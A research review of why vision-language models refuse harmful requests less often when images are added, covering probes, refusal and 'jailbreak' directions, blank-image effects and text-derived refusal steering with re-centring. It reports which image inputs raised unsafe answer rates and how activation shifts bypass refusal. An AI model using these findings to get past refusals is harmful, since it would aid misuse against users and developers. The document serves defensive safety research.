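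Token vectors can differ greatly in length between modalities. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unseen Bias* that visual tokens enter the backbone with an average length of about 40 in LLaVA-1.5 and 57 in Qwen2.5-VL, compared with about 1 for text tokens. In two other models, visual tokens averaged just under 5. A steering vector added at every position would therefore change the direction of visual tokens much less than that of text tokens, at least in early layers. These figures have little bearing on steering only at the last input token, which is normally text.

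### When a classifier carries over from images to text

If the gap were a constant, orthogonal offset, anything linear learned from one modality should work on the other. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) stated this idea as a theorem and tested it on contrastive encoders. They wanted to find image classifiers' errors by feeding the classifiers sentences, which are easier to collect than photographs.

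The theorem has three conditions:

- The gap g = x − y is the same vector for every matching image-text pair.
- The product g·x is the same for every image. This is what Zhang and colleagues mean by "orthogonal": images don't differ from one another along g, though they may all have a large component along it.
- After removing the component along g, the image embeddings average to zero.

The second condition by itself is enough to make the offset orthogonal to any difference in means. If g·x equals the same constant c for every image, then the mean of any set of images also has dot product c with g, so the difference v between two such means satisfies v·g = c − c = 0.

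The theorem concerns a linear classifier that multiplies an embedding by a matrix W to get one score per class. Zhang and colleagues shift the correct labels so that they average to zero, and training minimises the squared error between the scores and the shifted labels, plus a penalty on large weights. They prove that the resulting W satisfies Wg = 0.

To see why, write each image as x = p + τg, where p is the part at right angles to g and τ is the same number for all images. The p parts average to zero, and so do the labels, so the squared error splits into two terms:

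$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx-\tilde e\|^2=\tau^2\|Wg\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|Wp-\tilde e\|^2$$

Here $\tilde e$ is the shifted label. The last term doesn't depend on Wg. The other term and the weight penalty are both smallest when Wg is zero, so training removes any response to g. Then Wx = W(y + g) = Wy, so the classifier gives an image and its caption identical scores. Without the third condition, the classifier could use the constant component along g to correct its average output, and Wg need not be zero.

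#### How well real encoders meet the conditions

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for individual pairs and for classes, where they averaged the pairs that share a label.

| Model and data | Length of individual gaps | Cosine with the average gap, individual | Cosine with the average gap, class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, COCO photographs | 1.18 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | – | – | 0.83 ± 0.05 |
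| ConVIRT, medical images | 1.22 ± 0.10 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | – |
| VideoCLIP, video | 1.35 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | – |
| CLASP, amino-acid sequences | 1.33 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.12 | – |

They conclude that a constant vector approximates the gap well, particularly for classes. The approximation is rough for individual pairs. A cosine of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so only about half of the squared length of a typical gap in CLIP lies along the average gap. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also finds that the members of every pair are nearly the same distance apart, but gaps of equal length can point in different directions.

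To test orthogonality, they subtracted the average image from each image embedding and computed the cosine with the average gap. For CLIP, this was 0.00 ± 0.06. The mean is almost guaranteed to be zero because deviations from an average cancel out, so the evidence is in the spread. It is small, close to the spread of about 0.04 that random directions would have in CLIP's 512 dimensions. Images therefore vary little along the gap, though slightly more than the theorem allows. Chowers and colleagues, whose theory of training predicts a constant orthogonal gap, also found that real gaps are not completely orthogonal.

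#### Transfer in both directions

The main test used COCO photographs and their captions. A classifier had to identify which of 80 kinds of object were present. Zhang and colleagues measured the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the objects present and reports few that are absent. The figures below are macro F1, the unweighted average of the scores for the 80 kinds of object.

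| Linear classifier | Tested on the same modality | Tested on the other modality | Other modality, after re-centring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on images | 67.9% | 54.3% | 61.7% |
| Trained on captions | 66.3% | 48.3% | 47.7% |

A random classifier scored about 4%, which means much of what the trained classifiers learned carried over. Zhang and colleagues also report that the image-trained classifier gave the same answers for images and captions 96.4% of the time, but that is only 10 percentage points more often than a random classifier (86.4%).

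Safety researchers usually transfer from text to images, which worked less well here than the reverse. The caption-trained classifier scored almost 20 points lower on images than the image-trained one, and re-centring didn't improve its macro F1. It did raise micro F1, which gives common objects more weight, from 53.2% to 57.8%. A small nonlinear network transferred better from captions to images, with a macro F1 of 59.3%, or 61.7% after re-centring. A constant offset can't explain the losses that remain after re-centring, but weaker contrasts or rotated directions could.

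On ImageNet, a linear classifier trained on short text templates such as "a photo of a dog" scored 99.7% on held-out templates and 49.5% on images. Re-centring raised the image score to only 50.5%, compared with 70.9% for a classifier trained on images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the templates, which they consider too uniform for a classifier to learn good boundaries between classes. Steering vectors computed from a narrow set of prompts may have the same problem.

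Training on text could also change how a classifier labeled images. In one experiment, a classifier had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds partly by the background, because 95% of the waterbirds in its training photographs appeared on water. Zhang and colleagues trained it further using only sentences about birds outside their usual background. Its accuracy rose from 32.3% to 55.6% on photographs of waterbirds on land, and from 65.2% to 82.7% on photographs of landbirds on water.

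Gu and colleagues tested sensitivity to an offset more directly. They trained a captioning model on CLIP text embeddings, adding the same vector to every embedding and rescaling the result to length 1, and then gave the model image embeddings. With no added vector, the model scored 94.4 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Random vectors of length 0.5 lowered the score only to 92.5, and vectors of length 2 lowered it to 73.7.

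The direction of the shift also mattered. A shift of 0.8 towards the images gave 92.8, and a shift of the same size away from them gave 84.3. The model was trained with random noise, which probably made it less sensitive to shifts than a plain linear direction would be.

### Four ways to remove a gap

Sharma and Saxena examined 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, using CLIP and SigLIP. They pooled the image and text embeddings and found the direction, u, along which the pooled set varies most. On data they hadn't used to find it, u accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text averages. The vector between the averages therefore nearly coincides with the main direction of variation in the whole space. Having a single direction is not itself a finding, because the difference between any two averages is a single vector.

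Papers describe several operations as removing the gap. Sharma and Saxena compare four, which have different effects on an embedding z:

- **Fixed shift:** subtract the modality's average coordinate along u. Individual differences along u remain.
- **Projection:** subtract the embedding's whole coordinate, giving z − (z·u)u. Individual differences along u disappear too.
- **Projection and rescaling:** project, then scale the result to length 1.
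- **Re-centring:** subtract the modality's full average vector, which can also have components outside u, then scale to length 1.

They tested each operation on image classification with text labels and on two kinds of retrieval. Standard retrieval finds the captions for an image or the image for a caption. Mixed retrieval searches a collection of both images and texts. The table gives the change in each task's score, in percentage points for classification and on a scale from 0 to 1 for retrieval.

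| Operation | Classification accuracy | Standard retrieval | Mixed retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed shift | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Projection | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Projection and rescaling | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Re-centring | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The derivation for a safety direction also explains the classification result. The sign of $(t_1-t_2)\cdot x$ determines the choice between two classes with descriptions $t_1$ and $t_2$, so each pair of classes has its own direction $w = t_1-t_2$. Shifting the image by an amount $b$ along $u$ changes this score by $b(w\cdot u)$. The change is zero only if both descriptions have the same coordinate along $u$, and in practice they differed enough for the fixed shift to alter 27% of predictions. It turned 7.8% of all answers from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell by only about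 2 percentage points.

In standard retrieval, rescaling the embeddings after projection causes additional damage. Projection leaves the embeddings with different lengths, and scaling them back to length 1 multiplies each candidate's score by a different factor, which can put a worse match ahead of a better one. Projection and rescaling reduced the average retrieval score from 0.851 to 0.707. A correction to the scaling, which Sharma and Saxena derived from the geometry, raised it to 0.844.

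Removing the gap improves mixed retrieval because the gap otherwise sorts the results by modality. In the main test, the correct answer to an image query was always a text and vice versa, but the unmodified encoders ranked items of the query's own modality first and scored 0.0002. Projection raised the score to 0.216 and re-centring raised it to 0.242, while removing the direction with the second-most variation barely helped. The test's design favours gap removal, but re-centring also raised the score from 0.454 to 0.689 on a separate benchmark where correct answers could share the query's modality.

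Re-centring didn't make the two modalities alike. In 21 of the 23 combinations, images and texts still had distinguishable distributions afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues, like Sharma and Saxena, studied the output embeddings of contrastive encoders and did not test refusal. Sharma and Saxena state that their account doesn't extend directly to models that generate text. Finding out whether re-centring can make a text refusal direction work on images requires measuring how much of the activation gap inside the backbone lies along that direction, and whether harmful and harmless image requests differ along it as strongly as text requests do.

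## The view that images make harmful requests look safe

A vision-language model that refuses a harmful request in text may answer it when the request comes with an image. Zou and colleagues attribute this to "safety perception distortion". In their account, the backbone learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the region of activation space that text occupies. An image moves the activation out of that region and towards the harmless side, so the backbone treats the harmful request as harmless and doesn't refuse.

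On this account, part of the shift that images cause lies along the safety direction, and harmful and harmless requests differ less once they include images. Re-centring could correct the shift but not the reduced difference.

### Early evidence from blank and noisy images

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier version of this idea in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They took 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless image that added nothing essential. They then added noise to the image, replaced it with a blank image or a caption, or left it out. The table gives the percentage of responses that a separate language model judged unsafe.

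| Input | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and original image | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| Question and blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| Question and noisy image | 57.2 | 32.9 | 55.3 |
| Question and caption | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Question alone | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

All the questions were explicitly harmful, and a blank image weakened refusal about as much as a photograph did. In these models, the loss of refusal therefore depended mainly on whether an image was present.

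Liu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the models' final-layer activations at the last input token varied most, then plotted the activations along them. Inputs with blank or noisy images fell near those with the original images, while captioned questions fell near questions without images. They concluded that safety training on text doesn't carry over to the region that image inputs occupy, and proposed a correction, CMRM, that moves activations back towards the text region.

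The plots show that images move activations. They don't show whether the activations move towards those of harmless requests, because every request in the plots was harmful. Final-layer activations at the last input token determine the first output token, so some of the separation may reflect that the models were about to refuse most of the text inputs and answer many of the inputs with images.

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, compared harmful and harmless requests using a dataset that pairs each safe image with one harmful and one harmless instruction, so differences between the images couldn't separate the two groups. In two-dimensional plots of last-layer activations, the original language models clearly separated the harmful instructions from the harmless ones. The vision-language models built from them still mostly separated the instructions when given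 text alone, but the two groups mixed when images were included. Guo and colleagues therefore attribute the mixing to the image input rather than to a loss of safety training when developers fine-tuned the models on images.

However, they averaged the activations over all tokens, including the visual ones. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens per image, far more than the number of text tokens in a short instruction. If the image comes first, the activations at those 576 positions are identical for both instructions, because tokens attend only to earlier positions. The two averages would then be nearly the same even if the activations at the last input token still perfectly separated harmful from harmless requests.

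### Probes trained on images and captions

Zou and colleagues measured the last input token in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They took 160 harmless requests from LLaVA's training data and 160 harmful ones from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that puts the harmful content in the image and keeps the question innocuous. Each request had three versions: one with a picture, one with an image of written text, and one with both. Every image input also had the captioned counterpart described earlier.

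They then trained a probe, a linear classifier that takes activations as input, to tell harmful from harmless requests at each layer. They used 128 requests from each group for training and 32 for testing. The approximate accuracies in the middle layers were:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captioned inputs | Captioned inputs | 90% |
| Image inputs | Image inputs | 65% |
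| Captioned inputs | Image inputs | 60% |

When the text-trained probe classified image inputs, it labelled about 95% of the harmless requests and about 70% of the harmful ones as safe. The much higher error rate on harmful requests supports the claim that images cause a shift towards the harmless side. If images had only weakened the contrast between the two kinds of request, without moving the average, the probe should have mislabelled both about equally often.

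The probe trained on images supports the claim that the contrast is weaker. It could learn its own threshold and direction, so neither a constant offset nor a rotation would have hurt it, yet it performed only slightly better than the text-trained probe. The test set had only 64 different requests. If the three versions of each request count as one observation, the 95% margin of error around 65% is about 12 percentage points, too small to explain the drop from 90%.

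A probe's accuracy shows how much information a linear classifier can extract from an activation, but not whether later layers use that information to decide whether to refuse. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the model may encode it nonlinearly or at other token positions.

A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on text models, and the probes scored above 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets. The paper then replaced the harmful content with something benign but kept the sentence structure, for instance by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B identified 99.5% of the original requests as harmful, but recognised only 20.6% of the benign versions as harmless. It recognised 96.0% of the benign versions once they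 were paraphrased. The probe had mostly learned how harmful requests in its training data were phrased.

Zou and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, so their probes could have learned similar shortcuts. The captions might explain the fall from 90% to 65% if those for harmful requests contain words such as "bomb" that a probe can easily detect. The wording of the questions can't explain it, because the captioned and image versions contain the same question.

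### How far the shift points towards the harmless side

At each layer, Zou and colleagues next compared m, the average shift in activations from captioned inputs to image inputs, with s, a safety direction that points from harmful to harmless and was computed from the captioned inputs. A positive cosine between m and s means that the images moved activations towards the harmless side. With m computed separately for each group, the cosine was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused.

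At a cosine of 0.7, about half of the squared length of the average shift lay along s, although the images also added visual information unrelated to safety. At a cosine of 0.2, the share is only 4%. Zou and colleagues conclude that the further an image moves a harmful request towards the harmless side, the more likely the model is to answer. They propose a correction, ShiftDC, that removes the part of the shift along s.

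They also tested a prompt that tells the model to examine the image and the request carefully before responding. In most layers, the prompt moved activations the opposite way, towards the harmful side, for both harmful and harmless requests. This could explain why such prompts reduce harmful answers but also cause over-refusal.

### Looking harmless or being about to answer

Another possible explanation for the correlation between the shift and the model's responses is that s tracks refusal rather than whether the model represents a request as harmful. On text, a safety direction such as s is hard to distinguish from a refusal direction, and Zou and colleagues took their measurements at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by refusal. If a model refused the captioned version of a request but answered the image version, its activation would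 probably move along s whatever caused the change in response, even if the model still represented the request as harmful. The effect of the cautious prompt is also consistent with this explanation, because the prompt makes refusal more likely without making harmless requests harmful.

The refusal scoring may have strengthened the correlation. A response counted as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "However", "illegal" and "important to note", so an answer that gave the harmful information along with such a warning counted as a refusal. Only responses without these phrases counted as answers, and in these cases the model is least likely to have recognised the harm.

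Zou and colleagues tested perception more directly by asking the models whether each request was "harmful, unsafe and unethical". The models classified image inputs less accurately than text inputs. This test measures the judgement of harm separately from the decision to refuse. But it doesn't show why the judgement was worse, because a model that failed to work out what the image showed would make the same mistakes.

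To establish that the shift causes the loss of refusal, researchers have to change the activation and observe the response, because the probes and cosines can't show causation. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, using requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused as text. When the requests came with images, the model refused 15.9% of them. Subtracting the average image-induced shift at one layer raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 15.9%. The shift therefore causes some of the lost refusals in that model, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does so by making requests look harmless.

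### What a caption changes

The comparison between images and captions assumes that the two versions differ mainly in modality. Zou and colleagues had the tested model write each caption from the image, the user's request and the instruction "Based on the request, describe the image." Such a caption can omit visual details, but it can also make the harm more explicit. A picture might show a man at a workbench with some wires, while the caption says he is building a bomb. The backbone then receives a word that features in its safety training, whereas it would have to infer the danger from the picture. The measured shift m would include this difference in content along with any effect of modality.

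*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models with images that either depicted a harmful activity or spelled it out in written words. Each image came with a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity. All ten models refused more often when the image contained the words. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 57.8% of the pictures and 89.2% of the written versions. Since both inputs were images, the presence of an image can't explain the difference. How explicitly the input states the harm probably matters, and a caption can also change that.

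The same experiment suggests that the low probe accuracy on image inputs may not apply to newer models. Nine of the ten models refused to answer for more than half of the harmful pictures, although the question itself gave no sign of harm.

Captions of harmless images can affect refusal too. A second test by Liu and colleagues paired ordinary photographs with 330 text prompts designed to bypass safety training. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 12.7% of the prompts on their own and 4.9% with a caption added. But on the 1,110 harmful questions, captions slightly increased unsafe responses, so a captioned input is not a neutral baseline. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) object to this evidence for a related reason and use explicitly harmful prompts instead.

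### The blank-image control

In one control, Zou and colleagues paired each harmful text input with a blank image. This largely avoids the caption problem because it adds an image without removing any content. The resulting shift still had a positive cosine similarity with s, and the models answered some of the requests. They infer that the shift towards the harmless side comes from the visual modality and not from what the image shows.

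The positive cosine is good evidence for this, but the models' answers to some requests are weak evidence without a text baseline. LLaVA-1.5-7B already answered 8% to 60% of the benchmark's text-only questions in each of the eight categories of harm. Liu and colleagues' results are more convincing because they include the same questions without an image. Adding a blank image raised unsafe responses from 1.9% to 56.9%.

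Other results from Zou and colleagues fit less well with the idea that any image has this effect. Averaged over the eight categories, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate was 22% for text-only questions, 18% for questions with generated pictures and 53% for questions with images of written text. If any image were enough, the generated pictures should have raised the rate too. However, the text-only questions were worded differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the image's effect either.

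The effect of a blank image also varies between models. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models, some with their reasoning mode both on and off, making 22 configurations in all. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, a blank image reduced refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3% and of harmless ones from 20.9% to 4.8%, as one would expect if it made every request look safer. Seven configurations became less inclined to refuse overall, but ten became more inclined to. The perception-distortion account may therefore describe LLaVA-1.5 and similar models, but adding an image does not generally shift requests towards the harmless side.

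## The view that models recognise harm but fail to refuse

A model might also recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Wei and colleagues argue that this is how images weaken refusal. In their account, the backbone still represents the request as harmful, but the image moves the activation from a region where the model refuses to one where it answers. If they are right, a correction has to act on the difference between refusing and answering, because the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

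### The objection to the earlier evidence

Wei and colleagues object that earlier studies used requests whose harm appears only in the image. A benchmark might change a question about hacking into personal devices into one about "this activity" and add a picture of hacking. The model may then answer because the wording is vaguer, not because of the image. Some harms, such as fraud or privacy violations, are also difficult to infer from a picture alone.

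The main comparison by Zou and colleagues kept the question the same, so the complaint about wording doesn't apply to it, but the complaint about depiction does. Wei and colleagues also raise their objection against the study by Guo and colleagues, but it doesn't apply there because that study used safe images and put the harm in the text.

### Explicitly harmful requests with images

To avoid both problems, Wei and colleagues left the harmful text unchanged and added images to it. They took 2,430 requests from two benchmarks, HADES and MM-SafetyBench, and paired each separately with a generated picture, an image of harmful keywords and a combination of the two, which gave 7,290 harmful inputs. They also sampled 3,000 harmless inputs from LLaVA's training data. They sorted the harmful inputs by whether the model refused or answered, and compared last-token activations in LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B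 and InternVL-Chat-19B.

At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5, the direction of greatest variation in the activations separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, including those the model answered. The direction of second-greatest variation separated refused requests from answered ones. Probes trained to classify activations as harmless, harmful and refused, or harmful and answered had nearly perfect F1 scores in the middle and later layers, whereas Zou and colleagues' probe was only about 65% accurate on image inputs.

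These scores show that the groups have different activations, but not that the model judged the answered requests to be harmful. The harmless inputs came from a different dataset, so a probe could succeed by detecting differences in style. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on text models lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on new datasets.

Differences between datasets can't be the whole explanation, because Zou and colleagues had a similar mismatch and their probe still performed poorly. The main change was probably that the harmful words now appeared in the text, where a probe can detect them whether or not the model treats them as signs of danger. Wei and colleagues also had far more data.

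The separation between refused and answered requests doesn't have this problem, since both groups came from the same benchmarks. However, it is weak evidence about recognition, because last-token activations that lead to "I'm sorry" should differ from those that lead to an answer.

### Warnings inside harmful answers

Wei and colleagues also searched the harmful answers for warnings about risk, illegality or ethics. They found warnings in a substantial share of them, even when only the image conveyed the harm, and took this as a sign that the model had recognised the harm.

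Their search probably overcounts warnings, because its keywords include stock phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to" as well as words like "illegal" and "unethical". In one harmful answer they print, "it is essential to" first appears in advice to cover one's tracks, though the answer also ends with a real warning that hacking is illegal.

Part of the disagreement with Zou and colleagues may come from how the studies score responses. A response that gives harmful instructions and then a warning could count as a refusal in their study and as evidence of recognition without refusal in Wei and colleagues' study.

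Even a real warning in the last sentence of an answer may reflect what the model has just written, rather than a judgement it made before it began to answer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness signal in text-only models at the end of the user's instruction and while the models wrote their answers. For some kinds of prompt, the signal was weak at the end of the instruction but appeared during the answer.

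### The direction from refusing to answering

To measure how far an image moves a request towards being answered, Wei and colleagues define what they call the jailbreak direction:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{answered}}-\mu_{\text{refused}}}{\|\mu_{\text{answered}}-\mu_{\text{refused}}\|}$$

Both averages come from harmful inputs with images, at the same layer. Subtracting one from the other gives a refusal direction with the sign reversed. Since both groups are harmful, the subtraction should remove most of what the model represents about harm in general. Zou and colleagues instead used a safety direction that runs from harmful to harmless text.

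For an image I and a text T, the image-induced shift and its projection onto d are

$$\Delta h=h(I,T)-h(T),\qquad p=\Delta h\cdot d$$

Here h(T) is the activation for the same text without the image. Dividing p by the length of Δh gives the cosine between the shift and d. This cosine was typically above 0.3 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless ones. Refused requests had lower values than answered ones. At a cosine of 0.3, d accounts for 9% of the squared length of the shift, so most of the shift lies in other directions.

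The difference between answered and refused requests is partly built into the definition of d. The result for harmless requests is more informative. If every image added the same offset along d, harmless requests would move as far as harmful ones, but they barely moved. Re-centring with a single image average would therefore probably correct harmless requests too much or harmful ones too little. The small shift is also consistent with d tracking the response, because the model would normally answer a harmless request with or without an image.

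The direction was fairly consistent across datasets and image types. Wei and colleagues computed it separately for each combination of three datasets and three types of image, and every pair of the nine directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 at layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5. They also used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answered request scores higher than a randomly chosen refused one, to measure how well d separated the two groups. The AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle and later layers, even for requests whose harm appeared only in the image.

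#### Effects of the image's content

Wei and colleagues next added different amounts of noise to harmful pictures given to LLaVA-1.5, to vary how much of the content was visible. The projection onto d and the attack success rate both rose as the noise decreased. Both were also higher for images with greater CLIP similarity to the request. In a better-controlled version of the similarity test, they ranked five pictures for each HADES request by similarity, so every rank contained the same set of requests and differences in the text couldn't explain the trend.

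These results count against the view that images make requests look safe. A clearer picture of the harm should make a request look more dangerous, yet the model answered more often. But some of the effect of adding an image doesn't depend on its content, since a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on HADES by 28 percentage points.

A relevant picture may also lead the model to treat a request partly as a question about the picture. When Li and colleagues added harmful pictures to explicitly harmful text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered some requests that it had refused as text alone. In about half of these cases, it referred to the picture before answering.

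#### A causal test

Wei and colleagues also changed LLaVA-1.5's activations without altering the image or text. Removing the component along d from the shift caused by the image made the model refuse more harmful requests, and moving the activations for refused requests along d made it answer most of them. Random directions had little effect. The direction d therefore influences refusal, as one would expect on either account. The test did not measure whether the model still recognised the requests as harmful.

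### Recognition without refusal in text models

The evidence that a model can recognise harm and still not refuse is clearer in text-only models. Zhao and colleagues separated recognition from refusal by studying the models' mistakes. When the models answered a harmful instruction, its representation at the end of the instruction was closer to those of harmful instructions they refused. By the end of the whole prompt, it was closer to those of harmless instructions they answered. Harmless instructions that the models refused likewise moved from the harmless group to the refused group.

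Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Removing the template tokens that follow the instruction made models refuse harmful instructions much less often, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions changed their refusals but had little effect on how they represented harmfulness.

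Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment is less clear about what the refusal direction represents. When they asked the model whether a request could cause harm, they counted "No" as a refusal. In an online discussion, a reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question rather than a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may produce words associated with refusal without a deeper decision to decline. The objection doesn't undermine their result for the harmfulness direction.

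*SafeDepth* (2026) provides similar evidence from another text model. A probe at layer 20 classified 62 of 200 harmful prompts as dangerous, yet the model gave harmful answers to them.

These findings make Wei and colleagues' account plausible, but they also suggest that Wei and colleagues looked for recognition at the wrong token position. They measured the last input token, where activations cluster by whether the model refuses. At that position, harmful requests that the model answers should lie near harmless ones that it answers, but they found the two groups clearly apart. Both results can hold, because two groups can be close together and still separable. Using different datasets may also have added to the separation.

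Text models can fail to recognise harm, or recognise it and still fail to refuse. Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt that led models to give harmful answers. One left the harmfulness signal strong but weakened the refusal signal, as Wei and colleagues' account predicts. Another weakened both signals, which fits a failure to recognise the harm. The third weakened the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, which neither account predicts.

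### A later refusal signal for image inputs

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) examined how refusal develops across a vision-language model's layers. At each layer, they converted the last-token activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then computed the cosine similarity between these scores and a vector with a 1 for each refusal-related token and a 0 for all others.

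The signal was weaker and peaked in later layers for indirectly worded harmful requests than for direct ones. It peaked later still when the indirect requests came with generated pictures. Jiang and colleagues attribute this extra delay to combining the image with the text. Requests with later peaks had higher attack success rates.

Direct harmful requests produced a strong signal throughout the layers even with a matching picture, so an image alone did not cause the delay. The delay also depends on the wording, which is the problem Wei and colleagues raised about earlier studies.

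The signal also mixes recognition with refusal. The list of 20 tokens includes "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also "illegal", "dangerous", "harmful" and "warning". A late peak could mean that the model recognised the harm late, or that it recognised it early and moved towards refusal later.

The signal was still useful for detection. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it distinguished MM-SafetyBench requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.997. The harmless requests again came from a different benchmark, so this figure may overstate how well the signal detects harm itself.

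### Different accounts for different inputs

Each account could be right about different requests. If the text states the harm, the backbone can process it much as it would without an image, so any failure is more likely to come after the model recognises the harm. If the harm is only in the image, the model may never infer it. Wei and colleagues' projection can't distinguish these cases because it was higher for answered requests in both, as expected of a direction defined by the model's response.

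Video models provide some evidence of recognition without refusal even when the text looks harmless. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *V-DEAL*, tested six such models on harmful videos:

| Question accompanying the harmful video | Harmful answers | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicitly harmful | 35.8% | 53.1% |
| Harmless-looking, on the same topic | 48.3% | 14.2% |

When asked to describe the videos, the models labelled the main attributes correctly 81% to 96% of the time, and models with better descriptions didn't consistently give fewer harmful answers. In all six models, harmful videos with harmless-looking questions scored lower along a refusal direction than harmful text did. The rate of harmful answers fell from 48.3% to 0.8% when a prompt told the models to consider the visual evidence before deciding whether to refuse.

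The models could therefore extract much of the relevant information from the videos. But describing a dangerous activity on request doesn't show that a model judges it to be dangerous while answering a different question. The older models that Zou and colleagues tested also judged harm less accurately from images than from text, so it remains plausible that they failed to recognise harm shown only in images.

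Newer models often don't show the problem with explicitly harmful text. Li and colleagues measured how often ten models refused such text with and without a harmful picture. Adding the picture lowered the refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 79.2% to 67.8% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but no other model's rate fell by more than 3.5 percentage points. In Wei and colleagues' own tests with combined images, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 50% to 85% of explicitly harmful requests, depending on the benchmark, while Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2% to 7%.

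A more direct test would apply Zhao and colleagues' method to requests that include images. If the image comes before the text, the last token of the instruction can draw on both. Researchers could measure harmfulness at that token and refusal at the end of the prompt, then check whether steering along each direction changes the model's judgement of harm or only whether it refuses.

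## The view that text refusal directions work on images and video after re-centring

Steering might restore refusal of harmful requests that include images, whatever causes models to answer them. D'Incà and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction computed only from text can make a model refuse harmful images and videos. They conclude that it can, because the direction still separates harmful from harmless inputs when an image is present. In their account, images also add a shared component that points towards refusal, so steering makes models refuse harmless images too unless researchers first subtract that component.

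Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS) needs no training and no harmful images. If it works for the proposed reason, the main obstacle to transfer from text to images and video is an offset along the refusal direction, not a weaker contrast or a rotated direction.

### Steering images with a direction from text

D'Incà and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions. They kept the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, then took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last input token. This difference, scaled to length 1 and written d below, points towards refusal. The two groups differ both in harmfulness and in the model's response, so we can't use d to separate recognising harm from refusing.

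In their first experiments, they steered with

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d$$

This formula multiplies the activation's score along d by 1 + α. With an α of 1, a score of 3 becomes 6 and a score of −3 becomes −6, so the formula amplifies the existing score whether it is positive or negative, including any part that comes from an offset along d.

Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B were asked to caption images from ViSU, a dataset with 5,000 test pairs of safe and unsafe images. The unsafe images cover 20 categories, such as violence, nudity and drug use. With α at 1, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones at most layers. Since the refusal direction d came from text alone, this was the first evidence that it transfers to images.

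Steering also caused heavy over-refusal. Steering at some of the layers that produced the most refusals of unsafe images also produced many refusals of safe ones, and at layer 10 it made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of safe images. Raising α made Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse more safe and unsafe images, and reduced accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images from many academic subjects. Gemma 3 tolerated less steering, and its safety was already getting worse at an α of 2.

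### The component that images share

To find out why, D'Incà and colleagues plotted Gemma 3's activations for safe images, unsafe images, refused texts and answered texts. The activations for both kinds of image lay well towards the refusal end of d. Zou and colleagues measured the opposite shift in LLaVA-1.5.

They estimated the shared component by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content. This meant they did not have to collect unsafe images, and it reduced the risk of subtracting part of the safety signal. After the subtraction, unsafe images lay closer to the refused texts and safe images closer to the answered ones.

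The result for safe images wasn't guaranteed, since re-centring on harmless images alone can leave typical photographs right at the threshold. In Gemma 3, photographs apparently score lower along d than plain colours, which leaves them a margin below the threshold.

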